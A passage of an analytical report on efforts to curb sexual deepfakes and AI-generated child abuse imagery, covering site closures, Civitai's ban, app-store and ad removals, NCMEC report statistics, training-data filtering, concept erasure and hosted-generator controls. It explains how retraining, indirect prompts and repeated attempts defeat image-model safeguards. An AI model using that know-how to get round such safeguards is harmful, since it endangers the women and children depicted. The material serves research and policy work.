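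Another objection, which Mitts describes, is that pushing extremists onto obscure sites makes them harder for the authorities to watch. The same objection applies to abusive imagery, although leaving a forum open so that police can watch it also keeps its victims' images in circulation.

The case for closing a site that exists to share CSAM is much stronger than it was for Kiwi Farms. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, covers child sexual abuse images, though countries still disagree about the boundaries. Police may therefore be able to seize the servers and arrest the operator. The owner of Kiwi Farms had publicly denounced its members' crimes, which may have left prosecutors without a case against him.

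## Removing the services that make sexual deepfakes

Closing a nudification service should reduce the number of new sexual deepfakes, including those that hash lists miss on first upload, but only if its customers have no other way to make them. This differs from taking Parler or Kiwi Farms offline, because those sites gave people somewhere to post and their users had to find another site.

The effect of removing a service depends on where the model runs. Nudification services typically run it for their customers, through a website or a bot on a messaging app. The customer uploads a photograph, spends credits and gets back a fake, and can no longer do this once the service closes. Other people download a model and run it on their own computers. Closing the site that supplied the model doesn't stop them from using it or passing on copies.

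People who use commercial deepfake services tend to be different from those who exchange models and technical advice. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) compared 282,154 comments on 4chan with 78,308 posts and comments on six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025. The Reddit forums leaned towards commercial services and contained links to 54 of them, while 4chan users exchanged models and technical advice. The nudification model mentioned most often on 4chan came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit. Closing websites should therefore affect people like the Reddit users much more than those on 4chan.

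### The companies behind a nudification site

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes nearly 200 nudifying programs that rely on a few open-source models. The operators get much of what else they need from ordinary companies, any of which could stop serving them.

| Supplier | What it provides | What happens if it withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting, domain and security firms | a working address | the site goes offline until it finds a replacement |
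| App stores | installation on phones | new users cannot install the app from the store |
| Search engines and advertising networks | new visitors | existing customers can still return |
| Sign-in providers | a quick way to log in | users have to create an account |
| Payment firms | income | the operator has to find another way to charge |
| Model-sharing sites | altered models | copies that people have downloaded still work |

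Some of these suppliers are well-known companies. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined ten leading nudification sites for *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Five used Cloudflare, which dropped Kiwi Farms as a customer, and six let visitors log in with a Google account.

How visitors reach nudify sites shows how much each supplier matters. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that 52.4% of traffic to the ten most popular sites came from people going straight to the address. Search engines brought 25%, links from other websites 16.1%, social media 3.6% and display advertisements 2.7%.

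Advertising and social media together therefore account for only about 6% of visits. Their share of new customers is probably higher, because many direct visitors must have used the site before. If all direct visitors had, search engines would bring in just over half of the remaining visitors, and advertising and social media about 13%. This is a rough estimate, because some direct visits are really clicks on links in private messages. On these figures, removing the sites from search results would keep more newcomers away than removing every advertisement, but nobody seems to have tested this.

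### Visitors and income

ISD counted over 40 million unique visitors a month to nudification sites, including 9 million to the largest site. Someone who uses several sites may be counted more than once. On 1 April 2026, 163 of the sites were open to visitors from the UK, and only two of those checked that users were over 18.

Indicator's ten sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Traffic to one of them had more than doubled, so there were large shifts between services despite the small overall rise. Comparing Indicator's total with ISD's does not show a fourfold increase, because Indicator counted visits to a few sites and ISD counted visitors to many.

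Income estimates are much less certain because the operators do not publish accounts. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an Indicator estimate of over $36 million for the nudification economy. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reports that the sites charge monthly subscriptions or sell coins, and that more of them now turn a single photograph into a short explicit video.

### Downloadable models of real people

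Anyone can adapt an open-weight image model by training it further on a small set of pictures. People usually save the result as an adapter, a small file that changes what the original model produces. An adapter trained on photographs of one woman lets its user generate any number of new pictures of her.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, the largest site for sharing altered image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers also labelled by hand a separate sample of models from Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 models of real people in that sample, 96% depicted women.

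The people labelled "celebrities" were often not very famous. Over 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. *MONET*, a 2026 study by Zihao Wang, Jiacen Xu and Zilong Lin (unrelated to the image collection of the same name), found 16 models whose developers openly said they had trained them on a particular content creator's social media posts.

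The Oxford count covers models that can imitate a real person, however people use them. About 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai banned sexual images of real people but allowed the models, so developers had good reason to leave such tags off. The share of models used for sexual images is unknown. Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, because one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures.

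A small number of people supplied most of this material. Only 2,804 users had uploaded a celebrity model. Half of them had uploaded just one, while one user had uploaded 975. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 paid requests on Civitai up to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 asked for a real person's likeness. These requests were also more concentrated among a few users than other requests were.

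### Measured and announced results

Governments, companies and campaigners have tried several ways to remove services that make sexual deepfakes, and most published results are counts of removals.

| Intervention | What researchers or journalists have measured | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of MrDeepFakes, 2025 | posts and contributors on three other sites | yes |
| Civitai's ban on real-person models, 2025 | copies on other sites, new uploads | no |
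| App-store removals, 2026 | apps removed and apps still on sale | no |
| Meta's action against advertisers | advertisements found and removed | no |
| San Francisco's lawsuit | settlements and closed sites | no |
| Letter from US attorneys general to payment services, 2025 | nothing yet | no |
| UK offence, 2026 | nothing yet | no |

### MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its main forum for sexual deepfakes. By November 2023 it held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, viewed more than 1.5 billion times, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The site also helped people make new deepfakes. Ding and Suresh report that the developers of a popular face-swapping program built it to promote their software. CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down* describes forums where users bought and sold custom fakes. The site's rules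 limited targets to well-known celebrities, but Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, found that it did little to enforce them.

In early May 2025 the site closed permanently, saying that it had lost data and that a critical service provider had withdrawn. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two as a single event and measured what followed on 4chan and two unnamed forums.

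They used synthetic control to estimate how many posts each section that carried sexual fakes would have received without the events. For each one, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a weighted average that had followed a similar path before the events. To judge whether a gap between actual and predicted posts could be chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections and ranked the results, with 1 as the clearest break from the earlier pattern.

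| Section | Extra posts a week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| First forum, fakes | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Second forum, AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Second forum, fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Second forum, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 |

Three sections became clearly busier than predicted, and none showed a clear fall. The number of new contributors also rose, by about 111 a week in the first forum's fakes section and 11 a week in the second forum's AI section.

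Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved instead of shrinking. Their data are good evidence that the closure did not stop people posting fakes elsewhere, but weaker evidence that it caused the increases. Posting on the first forum began to climb in mid-March, weeks before either event. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April after an unrelated incident, so its usual level of posting is hard to establish. AI tools also improved throughout 2025, which would have increased posts of AI-made images much more than posts in the other pornographic sections used for comparison.

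The increases also seem too large to have come only from displaced MrDeepFakes contributors. In Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's comparison, MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over seven years, an average of about 130 posts a week. The first forum alone gained more than five times as many posts a week. Over the 23 weeks after the House vote, it also gained more than 2,500 extra newly active contributors, though some may have been the same people returning after a break.

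The study measured posting but not viewing. The site had over a billion views and a large audience who never posted, some of whom may not have looked for a replacement. The closure also removed a prominent place where strangers could find the people in its videos.

### Civitai

Civitai had more to lose than a site that sells only nudification. By November 2024 it had about three million registered users and had raised over $5 million from investors, according to Ghosh and colleagues. It tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025 and later banned all models of real people. Payment firms were pressuring it at the time. After its card processor withdrew, it announced a pause in card payments from 23 May and turned to cryptocurrency.

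The ban made such models harder to find on the site where most people had looked for them, but it could not remove the copies people already had. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation that found about 5,000 deepfake models on another large hosting site after the ban, roughly 15% of the number in the Oxford count. The other 85% are no longer all searchable in one place, though they may survive on private computers or in smaller collections.

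The best before-and-after figures come from Wang and colleagues, who tracked models that developers advertised for uses that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. Most were sexual, and many imitated copyrighted characters. The day after Civitai's April announcement, a very large number of its models appeared in an online archive. Nearly four-fifths of the harmful models the archive gained that month arrived that day. Every model the researchers found there came from another site, so the surge was probably caused by a few people copying in bulk rather than thousands of developers leaving Civitai.

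As of May 2026, 997 models that Civitai had removed were still available through the archive. New uploads of harmful models to Civitai hardly changed, at 451 in April 2025 and 446 the next month. These numbers cover every harmful category, so they are weak evidence of the effect of the ban on real people, which would not have affected a pornographic model of a fictional character.

Wang and colleagues found only 935 models of real people across eight sites, compared with more than 34,000 on Civitai alone in the Oxford count by Hawkins and colleagues. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model with a particular tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for a limited set of keywords and kept only models that advertised a harmful use. The openly labelled supply may still have collapsed, but finding out how much of the gap the ban caused would require repeating the first count by the same method.

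Medeiros and colleagues see Civitai's policy as proof that a hosting service can act effectively. But they also found that in the months after the ban, 4chan users shared 156 adapters that imitated 141 female celebrities, often through temporary file-sharing services.

One weak point of the archive is that its mirrored copies of harmful models were traced to 424 accounts on one mainstream hosting site. About 80% of the collections that held these copies had no useful description, so moderators who wait for user reports could easily overlook them. Wang and colleagues recommend that model-sharing sites exchange hashes of banned models, as platforms do for images. This would catch exact copies but not retrained models, whose files would have different hashes.

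### App stores and advertisements

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported more than 100 nudification apps in the Apple and Google stores. Each company removed more than two dozen, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The Tech Transparency Project then searched again and found new ones. After it published this second report, *Dangerous by Design*, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

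The stores evidently can remove these apps when someone sends them a list, but the two reports suggest that the stores' own checks let replacements through. Neither report measured whether people who lost an app stopped making fakes or switched to a website that makes them.

Meta's advertising system has a similar problem with repeat offenders. In *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, Indicator counted 11,336 ads for nudification services on Meta's platforms. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but an ad can bring in customers before it comes down. At least 5,909 of the ads, just over half, promoted web addresses or publishers that Indicator had already encountered. Meta could have blocked many of those with a simple list of known offenders, much as a hash list is used to block known images.

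Indicator's *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta* notes that Meta has also sued a company that runs a large network of nudification services. Lawsuits and removals have not ended the advertising, and Indicator found more than 25,000 such advertisements in 2025. That total depends partly on how hard Indicator's reporters searched, so it cannot show whether the advertising grew or shrank.

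Removing every advertisement would probably have little effect on the largest services. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports that the advertisements usually promote small sites and apps with tens of thousands of visits or downloads. The most popular services rely more on links from adult websites and on repeat customers, which fits ISD's traffic figures.

### Payments and lawsuits

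In August 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of US states, asked Apple Pay and Google Pay to stop handling payments for services that make sexual deepfakes. No published figures show how the companies responded or whether any service lost income.

Civitai is the best example of what payment firms can and cannot achieve. It banned AI models of real people while under pressure over card payments, but it stayed open when it could no longer take cards. A service that sells only fake nudes could not make a similar change and stay in business, so its operator has a strong incentive to move to cryptocurrency or disguise the payments. The operator would still lose revenue, because some customers would not follow, especially those who have never used cryptocurrency.

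A lawsuit by San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, has produced two settlements and shut down 11 websites in California, according to Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. That is a real achievement, since the operators often hide who and where they are. But traffic to the leading sites stayed steady during 2025, and nobody has published figures on where the closed sites' customers went. Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* describes a market that adapted after moderation and legal action closed some services.

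### The UK offence

Older laws mostly punish the person who shares a sexual deepfake or, in some countries, the person who makes it. The UK has now made it an offence to make or supply a tool for creating them. In May 2026 the ban was still to come, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes*. The government had proposed it as an amendment to the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, along with fines or prison for senior executives of firms that do not comply.

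The legal term for these tools is "purported intimate image generators". On 15 October 2026 the Home Office published guidance for police on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, which refers to sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. There appear to be no reports of a prosecution yet.

The offence fills a gap that Medeiros and colleagues identified a few months earlier, when they argued that even laws against generating images did not deter the people who distribute the tools. It gives police a reason to act before anyone has made a fake of a particular victim. It should also help hosting companies and app stores justify dropping a service, because they no longer have to rely on their own content rules.

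The offence's reach is less certain. Many operators are probably abroad, where British police cannot simply arrest them. Proving a tool's purpose should be easy for a website that advertises fake nudes and harder for an adaptable model with lawful uses. ISD counted 163 sites open to UK visitors in April 2026, which is a useful baseline. Repeating the count a year after the offence took effect would show whether the number had fallen. Also counting the sites open to visitors in a country without such a law would help show whether the offence contributed to any fall.

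### Casual users and school pupils

Supporters of these measures can accept that committed users will carry on. They argue that a pupil who makes a fake on impulse will not learn to run a model at home, so a little extra cost or effort may be enough to stop him.

If that is right, the benefit could be large even if the total number of images barely changes. Suppose 900 casual users each make two fakes of one person they know, and 100 committed users each make 100 fakes, mostly of celebrities but including two people they know. Together they produce 11,800 images and have 1,100 private victims. An obstacle that stopped half of the casual users would reduce the number of images by only 8%, but the number of private victims by 41%. A change like this could easily go unnoticed in counts of forum posts, such as those made after MrDeepFakes closed.

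School cases suggest that many offenders are casual in this sense. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 victims. The cases spread once pupils needed only a photograph and an internet connection, which is some evidence that ease of use matters. But making the tools slightly harder to use might not reverse the trend, because pupils now know they exist.

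Closing 11 of the 163 sites would leave 152 open, and a pupil who found one closed could try another in seconds. Access would become noticeably harder only if most sites closed, or if search engines and app stores stopped leading people to the rest. Age checks would obstruct pupils more directly, but almost none of the sites had them.

Having to pay might deter children more than adults, since many children have no card of their own. But some services weaken that barrier by offering credits as an incentive, and one pupil with access can make images for a whole group.

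People without tools can also ask someone else to make a sexual deepfake. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan requests board and found that 86% asked for a sexual fake of a real person. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, and posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. People often fulfil these requests for free. Asking takes no more skill than using an app, but a pupil might hesitate to post a classmate's photograph in public and wait for a stranger to answer.

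Some newcomers learn to make deepfakes themselves. In 56.3% of the cases in which forum members began creating fakes, Medeiros and colleagues linked the change to people who shared guides or answered questions. They could not show that those members would have given up without help, but the finding undermines the idea that casual and committed users are two fixed groups. It also gives moderators a good reason to target the most active teachers.

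No study has followed pupils before and after they lost access to these services. The rise in suspected fakes reported to Report Remove suggests that removals are not reducing the problem, but it counts only reports, not all the fakes made. A better test would survey pupils anonymously in several areas before and after a large round of app removals or site closures, asking whether anyone had made a fake of them or a classmate and which kind of tool the person had used. If fakes from apps and websites fell and fakes from other sources did not rise by as much, the removals or closures would have stopped some pupils from making fakes altogether.

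## Controls in training data and model weights

Nearly all tools that make sexual deepfakes rely on models that someone else trained. The developer of such a model can try to limit misuse before releasing it, either by choosing its training data or by editing the model after training.

### What a model has to learn

An image model learns from millions or billions of captioned pictures. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it can turn random noise into a picture that fits a description. The weights normally hold general patterns instead of copies of pictures, so nobody can delete the training images from a finished model.

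A model can combine patterns it learned separately. One that has seen teapots and lighthouses, but never both together, can draw a lighthouse shaped like a teapot. Deleting every abusive image from the training data may therefore not prevent a model from making new ones. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that the US definition of CSAM has two parts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned each part from lawful pictures may be able to combine them, so a developer has to remove at least one part from the training data as well as the CSAM itself. The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

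Filtering is even less suited to preventing fakes of adults. A model can learn all it needs about nudity from lawful pornography, and the user supplies a photograph of the victim's face. Ding and Suresh note that the question of consent also makes it harder to compile a list of images to filter out than it is for CSAM. They add that many face-swapping and nudification programs use small, purpose-built models, which the data policies of large AI companies do not affect.

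### CSAM in the LAION-5B dataset

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the public web, which the German non-profit LAION published for research. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open-weight image models. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) checked LAION-5B using PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes, classifiers and a search for similar images. He found many hundreds of known abuse images, along with new candidates that outside organisations then verified.

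The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* traces some of the images to mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. The researchers did not look at any abuse images. They reported matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

LAION had filtered the dataset before publishing it, and withdrew it when the findings came out in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. To make it, LAION compared the original with 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian centre, plus others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Thiel had found to be live (LAION, 2024). It also removed tens of millions of other links that its software rated as very likely to be explicit and whose captions contained suspicious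 words.

The original dataset could have contained more than 2,236 abuse images, the figure LAION calls an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. That limit covers only links to files its partners already knew about, and LAION's cryptographic hashes would have missed altered copies and unseen material. LAION concludes that automatic filters are not reliable enough and recommends that developers also use hash lists from expert organisations.

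The clean-up also did not change models that developers had already trained. Thiel's report recommended that developers stop distributing models based on LAION-5B where feasible. The AI company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but that did not affect copies people had downloaded.

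### The surge in reports to NCMEC

Companies now scan training data for CSAM before they use it, and Amazon's scans have distorted the statistics on AI and child abuse. NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In the first half of 2025 it received 485,000, including 380,000 from Amazon that news coverage mistook for reports of AI-generated images. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives a full-year total of more than 1.5 million and notes that 1.1 million of these reports came from Amazon AI Services and contained nothing police could act on.

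The January 2026 account that all of Amazon's reports concerned known CSAM was wrong. In April, Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley that its staff had since reviewed all 1,098,047 detections and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false alarms, and Amazon retracted those reports.

The precision of the scan was therefore 0.4%, or about 250 false alarms for every real case. Precision was this low because Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold and abusive files were extremely rare in the data. Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. If there were two billion, the scan wrongly flagged only about one harmless item in 1,800.

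A loose threshold suits cleaning training data much better than reporting to a child-protection agency, because a developer with billions of pictures loses very little by discarding a million harmless ones. According to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC's analysts could not have spotted the errors. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack the information needed to act on them, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The Senate Judiciary Committee says Amazon now has people check detections before it reports them, and includes the files and their web addresses.

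NCMEC now gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000", which is close to the earlier total minus Amazon's reports. It has not explained the change.

| Type of report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
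| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| AI involved in an unspecified way | over 200,000 |

The last row was 133,000 in NCMEC's first breakdown, which left roughly 70,000 reports unaccounted for.

AI-related reports still rose about sixfold from 2024 to 2025, rather than 22-fold as in the original figures. The increase may have been larger, because Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those counted as AI-related, reports from everyone else rose about elevenfold. But most of the reports do not clearly involve a newly generated image. NCMEC stated that 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. That total combines the second, third and fourth rows of the table, and only about 4% of these reports are in the second row.

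Without the retracted reports, NCMEC's overall total for 2025 drops from 21.3 million to about 20.3 million, slightly below the 20.5 million in 2024.

Pfefferkorn blames the confusion partly on NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" checkbox. Companies ticked it for abuse images in training data, for newly generated images and for requests that produced no image. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed system but depends on what companies choose to report.

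### Filtering out unsafe images

Scanning for known CSAM removes only a tiny part of a dataset. Developers can also remove whole categories of lawful pictures, such as those showing nudity. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) is the best controlled test of such filtering. Its lead author also works for Black Forest Labs, which develops image models and provided computing power for the study.

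The researchers trained the same model several times, changing only the size of the dataset and its share of unsafe pictures. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate and self-harm. They then gave each model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones meant to draw out unsafe pictures, and used a classifier to assess the results.

| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe output, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Ordinary prompts |
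|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Removing all the unsafe pictures from the original dataset, where they made up 1.2%, reduced unsafe output by about a fifth. When they made up 5%, removing them reduced it by about a third. People using ordinary prompts would have noticed no difference.

The proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 20.6% of output was unsafe when the dataset held eight million pictures and 26.2% when it held one million. Filtering reduced nudity and sexual content the most, probably because a model needs examples of them in its training data to depict them, whereas a scene can be hateful without containing any unusual object.

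These results suggest that removing known CSAM alone will barely change what a model can do. The 2,236 links that LAION matched made up 0.000038% of its dataset, and the smallest nonzero unsafe share that Friedrich and colleagues tested was over 15,000 times larger. Removing the files is still essential because possessing them is a crime, and a model that memorised one could reproduce an image of a real victim's abuse.

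The most important result in the table is that unsafe output was still 16.6% after complete filtering. Unsafe pictures that the filter missed do not explain this, because unsafe output was still 13.6% when the researchers kept only pictures that four different classifiers all rated as safe. It rose to 23.1% when they trained on filtered pictures from the web instead of AI-generated ones. They think the model was combining harmless elements into unsafe pictures. Replacing the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings reduced unsafe output to 9.6%.

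Filtering had no measurable effect on average picture quality or on how well pictures matched their prompts. These figures do not estimate how often a model would produce CSAM or NCII, because the researchers could not lawfully test for CSAM and many of the pictures they counted as unsafe would be legal.

### Filtering out children

Creţu and colleagues tested the recommendation to remove images of children. They compared more than 20 automated ways of finding these images. The best found 94% of them, which would still leave millions in a dataset of billions. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures of people that did not include a child. When the researchers applied it to CC3M, a general collection of 2.3 million captioned images, it removed 27% of the images, although only about 7% showed children.

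They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and compared how easily each could produce an unwanted combination. Since a test with CSAM would be illegal, they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Their measure of difficulty was the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, this is the smallest n for which:

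1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ 0.95

With r at 25%, for example, n is 11. To raise n to 1,000, a filter would have to reduce r to about 0.3%.

The filters fell far short of that. With the filtered models, 12 attempts were enough on CC3M and nine on LAION-Face, a collection of 34 million pictures of people. The filters did make the children look older, however. Raters judged them to be about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight for the unfiltered models.

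Further training on pictures of children removed nearly all the protection from filtering. The number of attempts returned to the unfiltered level on LAION-Face and was above it on CC3M. Filtering also made no significant difference once the researchers had adapted a model to draw a particular child.

A better detector would not solve this problem. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by testing an existing model on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. The model could not draw the character, whatever the prompt. After further training on pictures of the character, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. A perfect filter could therefore be very effective while the developer controls the model, but not once somebody else can retrain it.

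Removing children from the training data also affected how the models drew related subjects. The filtered model trained on LAION-Face was worse at drawing playgrounds, and the women in its pictures looked more like paintings than photographs. Both filtered models made mothers look older. A more precise filter fixed some of these problems but created others. Average quality scores mostly did not change significantly, so they can hide damage to particular subjects. Friedrich and colleagues relied on such averages, so their finding of no measurable loss of quality may have the same weakness.

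Other choices of what to remove involve the same trade-off. Developers trained Stable Diffusion 2 without the pictures that software rated as most explicit, but researchers later showed that it could still produce explicit images. OpenAI trained a model without any pictures of people, and its researchers could not get it to draw a person. Removing all pictures of people should prevent both CSAM and NCII as long as nobody retrains the model, but few customers want an image generator that cannot draw people.

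The substitute test is limited because glasses are much simpler than sexual conduct, and the models were small and based on an older design. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets because the filter would miss more pictures in them, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed concept erasure, which edits a finished model's weights to suppress a chosen subject. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares several methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion. In the table, a higher erasure score means the model suppressed the subject better, and a higher prompt-match score means it followed other prompts better.

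| Version and method | Erasure score | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, unedited | 14.2% | 25.8 |
| 1.4, CeFlune | 96.8% | 24.6 |
| 1.4, SAeUron | 100% | 14.1 |
| 3, unedited | 31.4% | 25.4 |
| 3, CeFlune | 96.8% | 24.8 |
| 3, SalUn | 92.8% | 25.8 |
| 3, ConceptPrune | 97.8% | 15.2 |

CeFlune, the paper's own method, suppressed nearly all of the targets with little damage to the model's other abilities. SAeUron and ConceptPrune scored slightly higher on erasure but badly damaged the model's ability to follow other prompts. A developer would probably accept 97% erasure instead of 100% to keep the model working, but for CSAM even a 3% failure rate matters if a user can keep trying. By the formula above, a user with a 3% chance per attempt would need about 99 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

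Such scores also depend heavily on the test. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 subjects, including objects, celebrities and art styles. Most methods did noticeably worse when a prompt did not name the subject directly. For instance, a model edited to erase dogs could still generate an image of one. This suggests that the edits had largely broken the link between the subject's name and its image, but left the model able to generate the subject.

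Most methods also damaged similar subjects more than unrelated ones. The edited models took two to eight times as long as the originals to make a picture and were, to varying degrees, more biased towards depicting men and white people. Average picture quality was mostly as good as before.

Erasing a concept from a model can also move its properties to another subject. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that when researchers tried to erase "couch", the word "large" became attached to a doughnut in the same prompt. A comparable error in a control meant to suppress sexual content could put a sexual feature on the wrong person, so developers need to test edited models with ordinary prompts as well as forbidden ones.

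Erasure could make it harder to produce sexual images of a celebrity whose face the model has learned, but it can do little for a schoolgirl or a colleague, because the model has never learned her name or face.

### Why open weights are harder to protect

When a company runs a model on its own servers, users see only its output. The company can check requests, block images, close accounts and replace the model if it finds a flaw. Whoever downloads an open-weight model controls all of this instead. That person can remove a separate safety filter or train the model further, and the developer may never know. The developer can stop offering the file but, as with the models that Civitai removed, cannot recall copies already downloaded.

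Safeguards in the weights last longer than a separate filter because nobody can simply switch them off, but further training can still weaken them. This could happen by accident when a designer only wants better-looking pictures. Friedrich and colleagues gave their models extra training on attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated as safe, and unsafe output from the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the model trained on the most unsafe data, but the gap shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

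Developers cannot easily prevent retraining without losing much of the benefit of open weights, since artists, researchers and small companies routinely adapt models for lawful purposes. Creţu and colleagues suggest that restoring a removed ability should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. Neither of the filters they tested came close to meeting this standard, and they conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

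### Whether filtering only delays misuse

The case for filtering before release is that it makes misuse harder for everyone who uses the model unmodified. Friedrich and colleagues found that it reduced unsafe output with no measurable loss of average quality, and that part of the reduction remained after further training. A filter also works without monitoring users, and it may stop people who would give up after a few prompts.

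The argument that filtering only delays misuse rests on the retraining results and on how people share models. One person can undo a safeguard for many others. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a filtered model and 950 of them could not retrain it themselves. If one of the other 50 publishes an altered copy and 800 of the 950 find it, the filter stops 150 people instead of 950. Such sharing does happen, as the IWF found models on offer in a dark web forum. Older models also remain available, so the filter doesn't stop people who are content to use those.

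The delay is therefore more useful when altered copies are hard to find. Filtering could still stop many casual users if the copies circulate only in closed forums, but it will not stop most users if the copies are on a popular website or power a nudification app. Filtering and action against the sites that supply altered models should work better together than either does alone, although no study has measured their combined effect.

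Creţu and colleagues doubt that a small increase in difficulty would deter people seeking CSAM, who already break the law and use sophisticated means to obtain it. That is a reasonable judgement about committed offenders, but their experiments tested only what a model could do, so they do not show how many less determined users would give up. The retraining results are still a strong reason for developers not to treat filtering as sufficient when deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because they cannot withhold the model afterwards.

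## Controls in hosted image generators

A hosted image generator runs on a company's servers, and people use it through a website, an app or a chatbot. The company keeps control it would lose by releasing the model's weights, so it can stop an abusive image before anyone has a copy to share.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without her clothes. The table shows how a service with a full set of controls would handle the request at each stage.

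| Stage | What the service does | What it can know that a social platform usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | asks for an email address, a payment card or proof of age | who is using the generator |
| Prompt and upload filter | checks the wording and compares the photograph with hash lists | what the user wants, and what the original looked like |
| Model refusal | declines requests that its training marked as harmful | the earlier conversation, which can make a vague request clear |
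| Output classifier | scores the finished picture before the user sees it | how the result differs from the original |
| Log | records requests and results | failed attempts, and other pictures made from the same photograph |
| Account ban | closes the account | whether the user kept trying after a refusal |
| Report | sends the case to NCMEC or the police | that AI made the picture, and on whose instructions |

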